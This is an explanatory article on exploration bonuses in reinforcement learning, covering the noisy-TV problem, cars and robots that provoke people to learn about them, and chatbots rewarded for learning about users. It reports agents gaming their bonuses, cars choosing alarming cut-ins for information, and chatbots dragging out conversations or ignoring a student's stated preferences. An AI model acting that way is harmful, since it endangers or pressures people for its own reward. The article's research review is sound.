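# What goes wrong when AI exploration bonuses target people

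## What is an exploration bonus, and how does it fail when no people are involved?

An exploration bonus is extra reward that a learning machine earns for finding something new, surprising or informative. Engineers add it to the reward for the machine's actual job so that the machine keeps trying things when the job gives little guidance. It is also called intrinsic reward or curiosity reward, though the mathematics doesn't require the machine to feel curious. The idea dates from about 1990, and most of what researchers know about its failures comes from video games, mazes and other simulated worlds. These failures matter more when the machine is exploring a person, who can be harmed, can refuse, and may change while being studied.

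### Why reward runs short

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, picks an action and gets a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected sum of rewards. Designers usually give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. The task reward is the part of the reward given for doing the job the designers want done, such as points in a game or +1 for getting out of a maze.

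A reward that arrives only at the goal is sparse. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every policy it tries earns zero, so the rewards don't show which policies are better. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) placed an agent in a nine-room maze, in the room furthest from the goal. The agent didn't find the goal in any trial with the task reward alone, but with an added bonus for surprising events, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

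Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, write the combination in its usual form:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

The number β determines how much discovery counts relative to the task. Burda and colleagues set it to 0.01, without tuning, in five Atari games with sparse rewards, and scores improved in four of them. Current systems use the same sum. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) applies it to agents built on a model that handles both images and text, and reports a problem called "curiosity drain", in which the small network that generates the bonus learns so fast that the bonus vanishes early in training.

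### Belief, entropy and two kinds of uncertainty

Some bonuses reward changes in the agent's beliefs, which are the probabilities it currently assigns to the possible hidden facts. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives the example of a machine whose alarm goes off either once, at a moment the agent does not know beforehand, or never. The agent starts by assigning probability 1/2 to "never", 1/4 to the first possible moment, 1/8 to the next, and so on.

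Entropy measures, in bits, how spread out a belief is:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A belief split evenly between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90-10 split has about 0.47 bits, and certainty has 0. The starting belief about the alarm has an entropy of exactly 2 bits.

High entropy can have two causes. Before anyone has tossed a bent coin, part of the uncertainty about the next toss comes from not knowing how bent the coin is. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data would remove, and a few hundred tosses would remove nearly all of it. The rest is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however many times the coin is tossed, because it can land either way. An agent that could distinguish the two would spend its time on the epistemic part. Most problems with exploration bonuses arise because an agent can't tell from a single wrong prediction which kind of uncertainty it has met.

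### Five families of bonus

*Visit counts.* The oldest intuition is to pay for rarity. In the version that Viteri and colleagues analyse, an observation that the agent has already met N times earns

1 / √(N + 1)

so a first sighting pays 1, a fourth pays 1/2 and a hundredth pays 1/10. A cleaning robot with this bonus would head for the room it has entered least often. Exact counting breaks down with camera images, since no two are identical, and engineers then use approximations. In random network distillation, one network with fixed random weights turns each image into a list of numbers and a second network learns to copy its output. The copy is poor on unfamiliar images, and the size of the mismatch serves as a soft count.

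*Prediction error.* The agent carries a world model, a network that predicts the next observation from the current one and the chosen action. The bonus is the size of the miss:

‖predicted next observation − actual next observation‖²

Suppose a robot's model predicts that a ball will stay still when nudged. The first time the robot nudges the ball and it rolls away, the robot earns a large bonus. After fifty nudges, the model predicts the movement well and the bonus has mostly gone. Burda and colleagues found that comparing the raw pixels of predicted and actual images works badly, so most systems compare compressed descriptions of the images. One common choice is inverse-dynamics features, which come from training a network to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. This training favours the parts of the scene that the agent can affect.

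*Disagreement between models.* Here the designer trains several world models on the same experience and pays for the variance of their predictions:

Varᵢ [ fᵢ(observation, action) ]

Five models that have no data on what is behind a door will predict five different rooms, so the agent gets a large bonus for opening it. On pure noise, the models should all move towards predicting the same average, so their disagreement fades even though each of them stays wrong. Running several models takes more computing than running one.

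*Information gain.* This bonus measures how far an observation moves the agent's belief, from an old set of probabilities q to a new set p:

Σ p(x) log₂ [ p(x) / q(x) ]

In the alarm machine, an inspection that reveals whether the alarm will ever ring yields an information gain of exactly 1 bit, whatever the answer. Averaged over the answers the agent expects, information gain equals the expected drop in entropy, and many authors treat the two as the same. For a single observation, they can differ. If a surprising observation moves a belief from 90–10 to 50–50, the information gain is about 0.74 bits, but entropy rises by 0.53 bits. That observation would increase the reward of an agent rewarded for changing its belief and reduce the reward of one rewarded for becoming certain.

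*Learning progress.* The last family pays for the improvement in the agent's predictions:

error before the update − error after the update

Schmidhuber (2010), in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, gives the example of a room full of red and blue boxes. Each red box holds a new geometric pattern that is easy to learn, and each blue box holds a white-noise generator. Only opening red boxes improves the predictor, so the best policy is to open the next red box. An agent whose bonus was based on raw prediction error would be drawn to the blue ones.

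### The noisy television

Supporters of rewarding prediction errors argued that the reward would limit itself. An error attracts the agent to a situation, the model learns the situation, the error shrinks and the agent moves on. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, identified a flaw in this argument, which was partly his own. Where the environment is random, the model keeps making errors that training cannot correct, and the agent keeps collecting reward for them. He proposed rewarding improvements in the model's reliability instead. In a test world of 100 states, where some reactions were random and some fixed, this method reduced the model's error on the fixed ones up to ten times faster than random search did. He did not include an agent rewarded for errors in that comparison, so the test showed that his method worked but did not measure the problem it was meant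 to fix.

*Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007) later introduced the example of an agent in front of a screen of white noise. It also describes the opposite case, an agent that stays in the dark, where everything is predictable and there is nothing to learn. Researchers now call the first case the noisy-TV problem.

Suppose, for example, that the bonus is −log₂ of the probability the model assigned to what actually happened, another standard measure of surprise. The agent is in a maze with a corridor and a television that has 32 equally likely channels.

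1. At first the model predicts both badly, and both pay a bonus.
2. After some visits the model gives the view down the corridor a probability close to 1. The bonus there falls to about 0.
3. The model learns the television too, as well as anyone could: each channel has a chance of 1 in 32. Every change of channel still pays log₂ 32 = 5 bits.
4. Training compares the two, shifts the policy towards the television, and has no reason ever to shift it back unless the task reward outweighs those 5 bits.

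An agent can therefore fall into this trap even with a perfect model. Burda and colleagues point out that its expected bonus then equals the entropy of what happens next, so the agent will look for the place where that entropy is highest.

They then tested the thought experiment by putting a television in their nine-room maze, with an extra action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents that trained for long enough still came to reach the goal consistently. They had added the television because they had seen no such effect in their ordinary games.

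The trap doesn't require true randomness either. Burda and colleagues point out that a weak learning algorithm, too small a model or a partly hidden environment produces the same problem. Schmidhuber's 2010 review gives the digits of π as an example. A short program can compute all of them, but a simple statistical learner that sees only a limited window of digits will never do better than guessing, so it can get stuck on π just as it would on a noisy television.

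People can behave similarly when they explore. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), 57 participants searched for money in a network of 61 images. Fifty of the images formed a region where moves led to random places and never to a reward, yet the participants kept going back there. Those with the most to gain from searching further did so for just as long in the fifth round as in the second, and some kept exploring after they had found the largest prize. A model based on novelty fitted their choices better than one based on information gain, which predicts that people would lose interest.

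### A television that is on, and one with a remote

Hou and colleagues distinguish two cases of the noisy television problem. In the first, the television is already on, so the noise is tied to a place. In their maze, this was a wall of flickering pixels in the middle room. In the second, the agent holds a remote control, so its own actions produce the noise. To test this, they made the "do nothing" action replace the agent's view with a random photograph, wherever the agent was in the maze.

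Some defences cover only one of these cases. Inverse-dynamics features keep what the agent can affect, so they should filter out a screen that flickers whatever the agent does. If the agent holds the remote, the flicker depends on its actions and can pass through the filter. Burda and colleagues tested a television that the agent controlled, and it slowed the agents that used inverse-dynamics features.

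Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, also found a trap in an unmodified game. In Bank Heist, an Atari game, a getaway car robs banks in a maze, and the banks move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back. An agent with a prediction-error bonus learned to drive in and out endlessly, dropping dynamite whose explosions it could not predict. Its score rose because banks sometimes appeared on top of the car, but the share of the maze it covered fell sharply. Anyone who watched only the score would have mistaken the trap for success.

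### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues start from a standard decomposition, in which expected squared error is the sum of three terms: noise, bias and variance. Variance is the part that more experience would reduce, and is what the agent ought to look for, but the agent sees only the total. Their remedy is to estimate the noise and take it away. The world model gets two outputs, one for the next observation and one for how far off that prediction is likely to be, and the bonus becomes

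squared error − η × predicted variance

where η is a weight that the designer sets. The training rule keeps the second output honest. Predicting a high variance softens the penalty for a miss, but it carries a cost of its own, so the network gains by it only where misses really are common.

In small grid worlds of four and six rooms, the prediction-error agent visited far fewer places when it could switch on a television, while the noise-subtracting agent was almost unaffected. In Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders with a similar device, the noise-subtracting agent did better than agents using pixel prediction error, inverse-dynamics features or random network distillation. Without the device, the agents using inverse-dynamics features and random network distillation did better. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the subtraction removes only noise, and that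 variance estimates become less reliable in unfamiliar territory, which is where an exploring agent is meant to go.

### Paying for progress

Hou and colleagues try to make Schmidhuber's remedy stable. Their bonus compares the current model's error with the previous version's expected error, which a second network estimates. They use this estimate because comparing the two errors directly on one observation can give a negative result even when the model has learned something. They prove that, with the estimate, the bonus is zero when information gain is zero, and otherwise at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. The proof assumes well-behaved, bell-shaped noise.

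Their main test was a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward. The learning-progress agent reached an average of 1,347.6 places across three versions of the maze (one without noise, one with the flickering wall and one with the rigged action), 7.6% more than the runner-up. Its lead came from the noisy versions, where it reached 1,434 and 1,340. In the noise-free maze, a rival method that rewards distance from recently visited places was slightly ahead with 1,276. On three Atari games, each with and without noise, learning progress had the best score in four of the six variants. Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down, but didn't lower it in Ms. Pac-Man. The method that scored highest on Space Invaders without noise scored zero when noise was added.

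A smaller experiment sets several families side by side. The agent drives a car in a valley, and one extra control freezes the car and returns random readings. Hou and colleagues counted how much of the range of positions and speeds each agent covered:

| Bonus | Covered, no noise | Covered, with noise | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
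| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Prediction error, inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Learning progress's six-point lead over disagreement in the noisy column is well within the spread between the five runs of each method. The collapse in the bottom row is far too large to be explained by that spread. Learning progress's protection against noise also has a drawback, since in the no-noise column, where the world is predictable, it explored less than both disagreement and plain prediction error.

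*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) treats these designs as versions of one formula, the current error minus a baseline. A baseline of zero gives the prediction-error bonus. Using the error just after an update as the baseline gives one-step learning progress, which is noisy because it rests on a single sample. The paper's own version uses the error that would remain after unlimited training, which a separate network learns to estimate. How hard something is to predict is easier to learn than the thing itself, so the estimate becomes useful early. In a deliberately simple grid world, this version produced a more accurate model, and did so faster, than prediction error, visit counts or random network distillation.

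### What remains unsolved

Researchers have not settled what should count as progress. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out that a network's measured error can stay flat, or even rise, while the network is building a representation that becomes useful later. During that period, a bonus tied to the change in error would show no progress or a decline, and the agent would leave too soon. Another newer method doesn't use error and instead learns how far apart in time two situations are. In *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026), it covered every place in a 256-by-256 grid that included a noisy region, though one grid is weak evidence.

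Viteri and colleagues raise a more basic doubt, because the agents they study maximise their bonus perfectly, so slow training cannot explain the failures. On startup, their alarm machine makes the agent choose permanently between inspecting and playing. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns the display off. Playing gives the agent a display of random digits and colours whose rule it already knows, and teaches it nothing that inspecting would not. Yet with the visit-count bonus, every optimal policy over any period of 64 steps or more skips the inspection. The same holds for a surprise bonus at any discount γ below 1, and for empowerment, a bonus for how much the agent's actions can influence what it later observes.

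An agent rewarded for information gain does inspect, at any finite horizon and any discount. But if the gain is summed forever without a discount, every policy scores 2 bits, since an agent that merely waits also becomes almost sure in the end. Two closely related bonuses, which measure the movement of the belief by other formulas, do worse. They give more reward for learning three facts one at a time than for learning four at once, because a sequence of small updates adds up to more movement. Viteri and colleagues construct a score that avoids all of these mistakes, but no general procedure can compute it.

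There is also no single best bonus. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2025) tested six kinds of bonus in many artificial environments and found that the ranking depended heavily on the environment and the purpose of exploration. A mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best result throughout, but these environments were small enough for the agent to keep a table of every state.

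### Four further failures

The noisy television is the best-known exploration bonus failure. Four others appear in the same literature but have been studied less.

- **Irrelevant novelty.** The new thing may have nothing to do with the job. Agents that Burda and colleagues trained on curiosity alone scored below random play in some Atari games, among them Atlantis and Ice Hockey.
- **Collecting instead of finishing.** If the bonus flows while an activity lasts, ending the activity costs reward. When Burda and colleagues put curious agents on both sides of Pong, the rallies grew so long that they broke the game's emulator. There was no task reward to pull the other way.
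- **Dangerous or irreversible exploration.** A bonus contains no term for harm. The agents of Burda and colleagues avoided dying in their games because death sent them back to an opening they could already predict, and by the same logic an unfamiliar way to die would have paid. Some choices also close off others: Viteri and colleagues describe a machine that reveals one of two facts, whichever the agent asks for first, and then goes silent for good.
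- **A bonus that never dies out.** Intrinsic reward vanishes where prediction becomes perfect, as Schmidhuber noted in 2010, but in a changing world it never quite does. Gruaz and colleagues treat persistent exploration as a virtue there, since valuable things may appear in places the agent has already searched. The cost is that the exploring has no natural end.

### How people become the target

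None of these formulas mentions or excludes people, and an AI system can end up exploring a person in at least three ways. The most direct is for a designer to reward it for learning about the person. Many systems contain a user model, which predicts a person's traits, preferences or next action, and a designer can attach the bonus to improvements in that model, as researchers have done with a chatbot.

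An exploration bonus can also target people without anyone intending it to. Under a learning-progress bonus, which rewards an agent for getting better at predicting what it observes, a wall gives no reward after the first look, and static gives none because it can't be predicted. People move, answer and follow habits that take a long time to learn, so they may offer the agent more learning progress than anything else in view. In simulation, a curious agent has already settled on watching moving figures.

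The remaining route is through ordinary products. A recommender system explores its own options when it shows a few thousand readers an untested kind of article to find out whether they will click. The uncertainty is about the articles, but the system can only reduce it by trying them out on readers.

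## What happens when a robot provokes people to see how they react?

A driver who wants to change lanes will often edge towards the gap to see whether the car alongside makes room. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) introduces a reward that leads a self-driving car to do the same. Most earlier systems estimated what other drivers would do next by watching them. This car also acts on the driver to improve its estimate. An action chosen for what the person's response will reveal is a probe, and much of the later research on probing robots starts from this design.

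### How the car chooses a probe

The car has to work out the driver's internal state, which in these experiments was either attentive or distracted. It holds a belief b about that state and updates it whenever the driver does something. If an attentive driver would probably have braked and this one didn't, the belief shifts towards "distracted". At each time step t the car's reward is

H(bₜ) − H(bₜ₊₁) + λ × task reward

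where H is the entropy of the belief. The first two terms are the exploration bonus, which pays for every bit of uncertainty the car removes. The task reward covers the driving itself, above all avoiding collisions, and λ is a weight that Sadigh and colleagues chose by experiment. In the usual formula for games the weight sits on the bonus. Here it sits on the task, so a smaller λ makes the car more exploratory.

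To plan for the bonus, the car needs to predict how each kind of driver would respond. Sadigh and colleagues recorded people driving in a simulator and applied inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. The result was a scoring rule for a typical driver, with points for speed and for staying in lane and penalties for getting close to other vehicles. They made a distracted version of this driver by lowering the weight on avoiding collisions. The planner then works like this:

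1. It takes a candidate series of moves for the next few moments, such as drifting to the left.
2. For each kind of driver, it computes the response that would score best under that driver's rule. To keep this manageable, it assumes that the driver knows the car's moves in advance.
3. It calculates what the car would believe after each response, and how much entropy would be left on average.
4. It adjusts the moves to improve the total reward. The car starts on the best series, observes what the driver really does, and plans again.

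Suppose the belief is 50–50 and the car has four options. The percentages here are only illustrative:

| Car's move | Attentive driver brakes | Distracted driver brakes | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 5% | 5% | 0 bits |
| Drift slightly | 30% | 5% | 0.09 bits |
| Nudge into the next lane | 70% | 5% | 0.37 bits |
| Cut in sharply | 95% | 5% | 0.71 bits |

The car learns nothing from a response that every driver would give. The bonus grows as the two predictions diverge, so the best probe is the one that different drivers would react to most differently.

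In this example, the most informative move is also the most alarming. The driver models make this likely, because the two modelled drivers differ only in how much they care about avoiding collisions. They would drive identically on an empty road, so the car can tell them apart only when a collision is a real possibility.

This bonus, like those used in games, has no term for harm. Cutting in sharply yields 0.34 bits more than nudging, so the car will do it unless the task reward, multiplied by λ, is at least 0.34 lower for that move. Sadigh and colleagues kept the task reward in the sum partly as a safety measure, so that the car would keep avoiding collisions while it probed people's reactions. But in a weighted sum, a large enough gain in information can outweigh the penalty for a dangerous move.

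### Eight people in a simulator

Sadigh and colleagues tested the car in three situations. In the first, it nudged into the lane of a driver beside it. In the second, it braked in front of a driver behind it, and in the third, it crept into an intersection that another driver was approaching. With simulated drivers, the probing car formed a more accurate belief than a passive one about whether the driver was attentive in every situation. The passive car sometimes mistook a distracted driver for an attentive one, or the reverse.

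They then recruited eight people aged 21 to 26, all with at least two years' driving experience, to use a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. Each person drove with both versions of the car, sometimes paying attention to the road and sometimes playing a game on a phone. Averaged over both versions, the car's estimate of the probability that the driver was attentive was 0.66 for attentive drivers and 0.34 for distracted ones. Probing raised the estimate for attentive drivers and lowered it for distracted ones, but the paper shows the size of this improvement only as curves. Its statistical tests give extremely strong results for only eight people, probably because every drive supplied many measurements. The tests can't show whether older or less confident drivers would react the same way.

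The task reward did restrain the car. When the human driver was distracted, the car moved back into its own lane, braked less sharply, or stopped at the intersection and even reversed. But it could retreat only after it had started the probe, because the evidence of distraction was the driver's failure to react as the car came closer. A distracted driver is also the least able to avoid a crash if the car pulls back too late.

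Sadigh and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their method. It needs a model of each kind of driver, which may be hard to obtain and may be wrong. It also assumes that the driver's state stays fixed, but probing might make a defensive driver aggressive, and the car would then be measuring aggression it had caused. They did not test whether people would accept being probed, and they warn that people might not always react well.

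### The case for probing anyway

A self-driving car that never probes can also misjudge what people want. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) simulates a human-driven car following a self-driving one at 20 metres per second, although its driver would prefer 25. A passive self-driving car treated the observed speed as the preferred speed, and its best estimate after 50 seconds was 19.86. A car that alternated five seconds of watching with five seconds of probing reached an estimate of 23.56. The simulated driver was a standard traffic formula with fixed settings, so it could not become annoyed or change its habits.

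Failing to probe can even cause a crash. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, a 2026 paper on merging, gives the example of a simulated car joining a motorway as another vehicle approaches and does not give way. Two rival planners overestimated the chance that the vehicle would yield, and hit it. The probing planner tested how cooperative the other vehicle was and merged safely. This is a single example, not a crash rate, but it means that a ban on probing would have its own risks.

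*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018), an extended version of the original work, reports that active estimation helped the car judge the driver better and also drive more efficiently.

### Probing only where a careful driver would

Chen, Hsu and Lee (2018), in *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*, kept the bonus but made it depend on how safe the probe is:

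total reward = task reward + β × safety score × expected change in belief

The safety score comes from watching a careful driver. One of the experimenters drove the "robot" car and ten participants drove the other one, acting as aggressive drivers in half of the runs and conservative drivers in the rest. If the experimenter took a particular action in a particular situation n times, its score is

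(0.05 + n) / (5.05 + n)

An action that the experimenter never took scores about 0.01, so it earns almost no bonus no matter how much it would reveal. Five demonstrations raise the score to about 0.5, and twenty to 0.8.

Chen and colleagues then ran 200 simulations in each of six scenarios, using simulated drivers built from the participants' recordings. They counted a near-miss whenever the cars were less than one second from colliding at their current speeds. In the three scenarios where the robot car had plenty of room or was moving slowly, near-misses were rare for every method (a rate below 0.02), and cars with a bonus reached their goal sooner than a car without one.

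In the other three scenarios, the cars started close together and the robot car was moving fast. The car with the unguided bonus was quicker than the guided one, but it had significantly more near-misses in all three. At the intersection, its near-miss rate exceeded 0.35, the rate an earlier study derived from film of ordinary city traffic. No cars crashed. A simpler car that always explored for its first two steps also caused many near-misses, so the timing of a probe matters as well as its form.

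Guidance therefore improved safety but somewhat reduced speed. Chen and colleagues also prove that a guided car can stay close to the best possible policy on all but a limited number of steps. However, the proof needs a β that grows as the lowest safety score shrinks. If the lowest score is 0.01, β must be 100 times larger, and then even the least safe action earns the full bonus it would have had without guidance. The simulations used a β tuned for the unguided car, so near-misses fell at a different β from the one the proof requires.

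More recent planners make the car more cautious when it is uncertain. In *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026), uncertainty about the driver gives the car more reason to probe but also makes its safety limit stricter. The limit uses conditional value at risk, which is the average outcome across the worst few per cent of cases. It is a constraint rather than a term in the car's objective, so extra information should not be able to outweigh it. The car stops probing as it becomes more certain about the driver, but a driver who remains hard to read gives it a reason to continue.

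The first reaction to a probe can also be misleading. *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) describes a lane merge in which the first probe makes the other driver look more aggressive. The car's belief about the driver moves to "neutral" and then to "cooperative" only after further reactions. If the car had acted on the first reaction, it would have misjudged a driver who was willing to let it in.

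### Robots that seek out strangers

When several people are nearby, the bonus also affects whom the robot approaches. In *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering*, Ji, Pan and colleagues (2025) built a robot that moves through a crowd and estimates people's personalities from how they walk and avoid each other. Its bonus is the total drop in its uncertainty, measured as entropy, about everyone it can see. The robot gains little from people it has already learned about, so it turns towards strangers. In one example, a familiar person and an unknown person approach the robot, and it steers towards the unknown one.

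In simulated crowds of up to 100 people, the bonus reduced the error in the personality estimates by an average of 29.2% and the remaining uncertainty by 79.9%. It also brought the robot much closer to people. With one simulated person in a ring-shaped corridor, Ji and colleagues counted 2,029 close encounters with the bonus and 82 without it. With 100 people, crowding caused so many encounters anyway that the robot had slightly more without the bonus. Someone alone with this kind of robot is therefore the most exposed to it. In a test with 30 simulated people, the robot never collided with anyone, but avoiding collisions is a much lower standard than leaving people undisturbed.

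The method worked less well on real people. Twenty adults moved a figure through a crowd in a computer game, and the robot sorted them into "active or aggressive" and "shy or tense". Its labels matched a personality questionnaire for 70% of them, compared with 55% if it had put everyone in the larger group.

Ji and colleagues also asked the participants to do the probing themselves, by moving one figure to judge another's personality. All of them approached their target, as the robot does, so provoking a reaction is evidently a natural way to find out about someone. Like the robot, they weren't always careful, and 40% caused more than three collisions.

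### Getting people to reveal their goals without guessing first

Even when nobody is in danger, a bonus for lower entropy has another weakness. It rewards the robot for becoming certain, whether or not it is right. Certainty and correctness usually go together when the robot's model of people is accurate, but a robot with a wrong model can earn the bonus by growing sure of a mistake. When Ji and colleagues made their simulated people follow slightly different rules from the ones the robot had learned, the robot judged people with normal personalities to be more aggressive than they were.

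*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) compares information gain with another approach in a cooking task. A person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 meals, and only the person knows which. The robot tries to bring about "critical decision points", where people with different goals would do different things next. It does this mostly by doing jobs that suit many recipes, such as fetching water or a spoon. Once those jobs are done, the person has to do something more specific, like adding kale to either the pan or the salad bowl, which reveals the meal.

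In simulation, the meals took an average of 18.7 steps when nobody made a mistake. Ghose and colleagues counted the extra steps that each method added:

| Method | Extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points, using the history of actions | 0.70 |
| Information gain, adapted from Sadigh and colleagues | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points, ignoring the history | 9.46 |
| Inferring the goal from the person's actions, without steering them | 11.0 |

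The robot that maximized information gain tended to commit too early. In a trial with a physical robot, it fetched an onion when the person was making a kale and tomato smoothie. Focusing on critical decision points doesn't fully explain why the other method did better, because a version of it that ignored earlier actions did worse than the robot that maximized information gain. Taking past actions into account when planning and preferring widely useful jobs both mattered.

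The size of the gap is uncertain. Ghose and colleagues adapted the rival method to cooking themselves, and their simulated cooks followed valid recipes without making mistakes or changing their minds. They compared the methods on a real robot for only two meals, with one of the researchers as the cook. Their own method added one step to one meal and three to the other, while information gain added seven and eight.

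A robot that chooses critical decision points can still provoke people. Ghose and colleagues also used the method in a game of hide-and-seek, where the robot came into view to make the hider flee. It then kept out of sight and watched where the hider went. In the kitchen, by contrast, the robot could learn by being useful because it shared the person's goal.

### How does it feel to be probed?

Researchers have measured what robots learn from probing people much more carefully than how people experience being probed. The participants who supplied driving data for Chen and colleagues said they felt unsafe when the other car changed lanes very close to them. Chen and colleagues mention this only in passing, and don't report ratings or how many people said it. An experimenter was also driving the other car in those sessions, rather than a robot.

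Ji and colleagues came closer to a direct measurement. They did not tell their 20 adult participants that one of the figures in the game might be a robot. Afterwards they asked whether any figure had behaved unacceptably, and 80% said no. They conclude that the method can keep people comfortable, but the evidence is weak. They had already reduced the robot's probing for the study, and they didn't ask the same question about a robot that only watched. Being approached by a figure on a screen is also not much like being approached by a machine in a corridor.

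For a further study with seven autistic participants aged 9 to 20, and eight others for comparison, Ji and colleagues added a limit based on how much contact each person had already had. A counter went up by 2 at every step the robot spent near the participant and down by 0.3 at every other step. As the counter rose, the weight on the bonus fell, eventually to zero. Because this limit doesn't depend on the robot becoming certain, it also protects a person who remains hard to read. None of the autistic participants had an outburst or became impatient, which the researchers took as a sign that they were fairly comfortable, though this would not detect milder discomfort.

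Gucsi, Tarapore and colleagues, in *To ask or not to ask*, also cap how much a social robot may annoy a user while it gathers preferences. They tested the cap in a simulated office, so the annoyance was simulated too.

In *Human Perceptions of a Curious Robot*, a larger survey about curiosity in general, 264 people watched videos of a robot that left its task to investigate other things. They recognized this as curiosity and thought it made the robot less competent, but the effect was smaller when the robot explained or acknowledged what it was doing. An explanation would be harder to add to a probe, because a driver who learns that a car is testing whether they are paying attention will probably start paying attention, and the car then can't find out whether they already were.

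## What happens when a chatbot is rewarded for learning about its user?

A chatbot can learn about its user by asking questions, whereas a self-driving car has to provoke a driver to find out whether they are paying attention. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, trained chatbots with a bonus for learning about the user and compared several formulas for the bonus. Some of the chatbots asked useful questions early and adapted to the answers. Others dragged out the conversation or insisted on a teaching style the student had said they didn't want.

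### The user as a hidden fact

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model learns from comparisons which answers people prefer, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that this model scores highly. Wan and colleagues started from a version that scores a whole conversation once, at the end, and saw two problems with it. This sparse score gives little guidance about which early questions were useful. Some kinds of user are also more common in the training data, so a chatbot can do well on average by serving the majority without learning who it is talking to.

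Their remedy treats the user's type as a hidden fact that stays the same throughout the conversation. The type might be "prefers stories" or "prefers hands-on activities", and it affects both how the user replies and what would suit them. In theory, the chatbot should revise its belief after each reply by Bayes' rule:

new belief in a type ∝ old belief in that type × probability that a user of that type would reply this way

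If hands-on students ask "can I try it?" four times as often as students who prefer stories, hearing that question raises the chatbot's belief that a student is hands-on from 50% to 80%.

Nobody can write down these probabilities for open-ended conversation, so Wan and colleagues used a separate language model as the user model. After each reply, this classifier takes the whole conversation and outputs a probability for each type. It stays fixed while the chatbot trains, so the chatbot can't raise its reward by changing the classifier. But the conversation includes the chatbot's own words, which can affect the classifier's output as much as the user's do.

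The researchers used two tasks, both with simulated users:

- **Teaching.** The chatbot taught a topic to a language model playing a student, whose instructions specified one of two learning styles. The reward model scored the teaching without taking the student's preferred style into account.
- **Exercise advice.** The chatbot interviewed a simulated user and then recommended one of eight exercise strategies. Each user had 20 attributes, such as age, occupation and physical limitations, and a fixed rule used five of them to determine the right strategy. An outdoorsy extrovert, for example, might need a team sport. The chatbot earned the task reward only if it chose the right strategy.

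### Six versions of the bonus

Wan and colleagues defined six bonuses, all calculated from the classifier's probabilities. Suppose there are two types and the classifier moves from 50% to 95% confidence in one of them. In bits where logarithms are involved, the bonuses pay:

| Bonus | What it pays for | If the 95% is on the true type | If the 95% is on the wrong type | Pays again if nothing changes? |
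|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAcc | Rise in the true type's probability | +0.45 | −0.45 | No |
| DiffLogAcc | Rise in the logarithm of that probability | +0.93 | −3.32 | No |
| DiffEnt | Drop in entropy | +0.71 | +0.71 | No |
| Acc | True type's probability, minus chance | +0.45 | −0.45 | Yes |
| Ent | Certainty (maximum entropy minus current entropy) | +0.71 | +0.71 | Yes |
| InfoGain | Distance between the new belief and the old one | +0.71 | +0.71 | No |

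DiffAcc, DiffLogAcc and Acc are grounded rewards, because they compare the classifier's belief with the user's true type. The other three reward confidence, or a change in belief, whether or not the classifier is right. Acc and Ent give a reward on every turn based on the classifier's current belief, while the other four give one only when the belief changes.

### How much did the bonus help?

In the exercise task, the chatbot recommended the right strategy 54% of the time before reinforcement learning. Wan and colleagues report on their project page that training with the task reward alone raised this to 68.5%, and that adding a bonus raised it to as much as 87.5%. A scripted adviser that used a decision tree to choose its questions reached 88%, so the best chatbot had little room to improve. Wan and colleagues suspect that the chatbot without a bonus had memorized links between superficial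 details and strategies, and so did poorly with new users. The chatbots with a bonus had learned to ask questions that distinguished types of users.

In the teaching task, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger language model from Google, compared pairs of conversations. It judged which teacher had adapted better to the student, and separately which conversation was better overall. The preprint gives these win rates against a chatbot trained without a bonus, where 50% would be a tie:

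| Bonus | Personalization | Conversation quality |
|---|---|---|
| DiffAcc | 75.25% | 40.25% |
| DiffLogAcc | 74% | 57.5% |
| Acc | 63% | 40.5% |

All three grounded bonuses made the teacher more personal, but only DiffLogAcc did so without making the conversation worse. The chatbot without a bonus had an advantage on quality because its only reward came from a model trained on quality ratings produced under the same instructions that the judge followed.

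The bonus also changed when the chatbot asked about learning style. After about 10,000 training steps, the DiffAcc teacher was asking in its first turn. The teacher without a bonus never learned to do this. The classifier could still guess its students' styles better than chance, mainly because some students mentioned their preferences unprompted.

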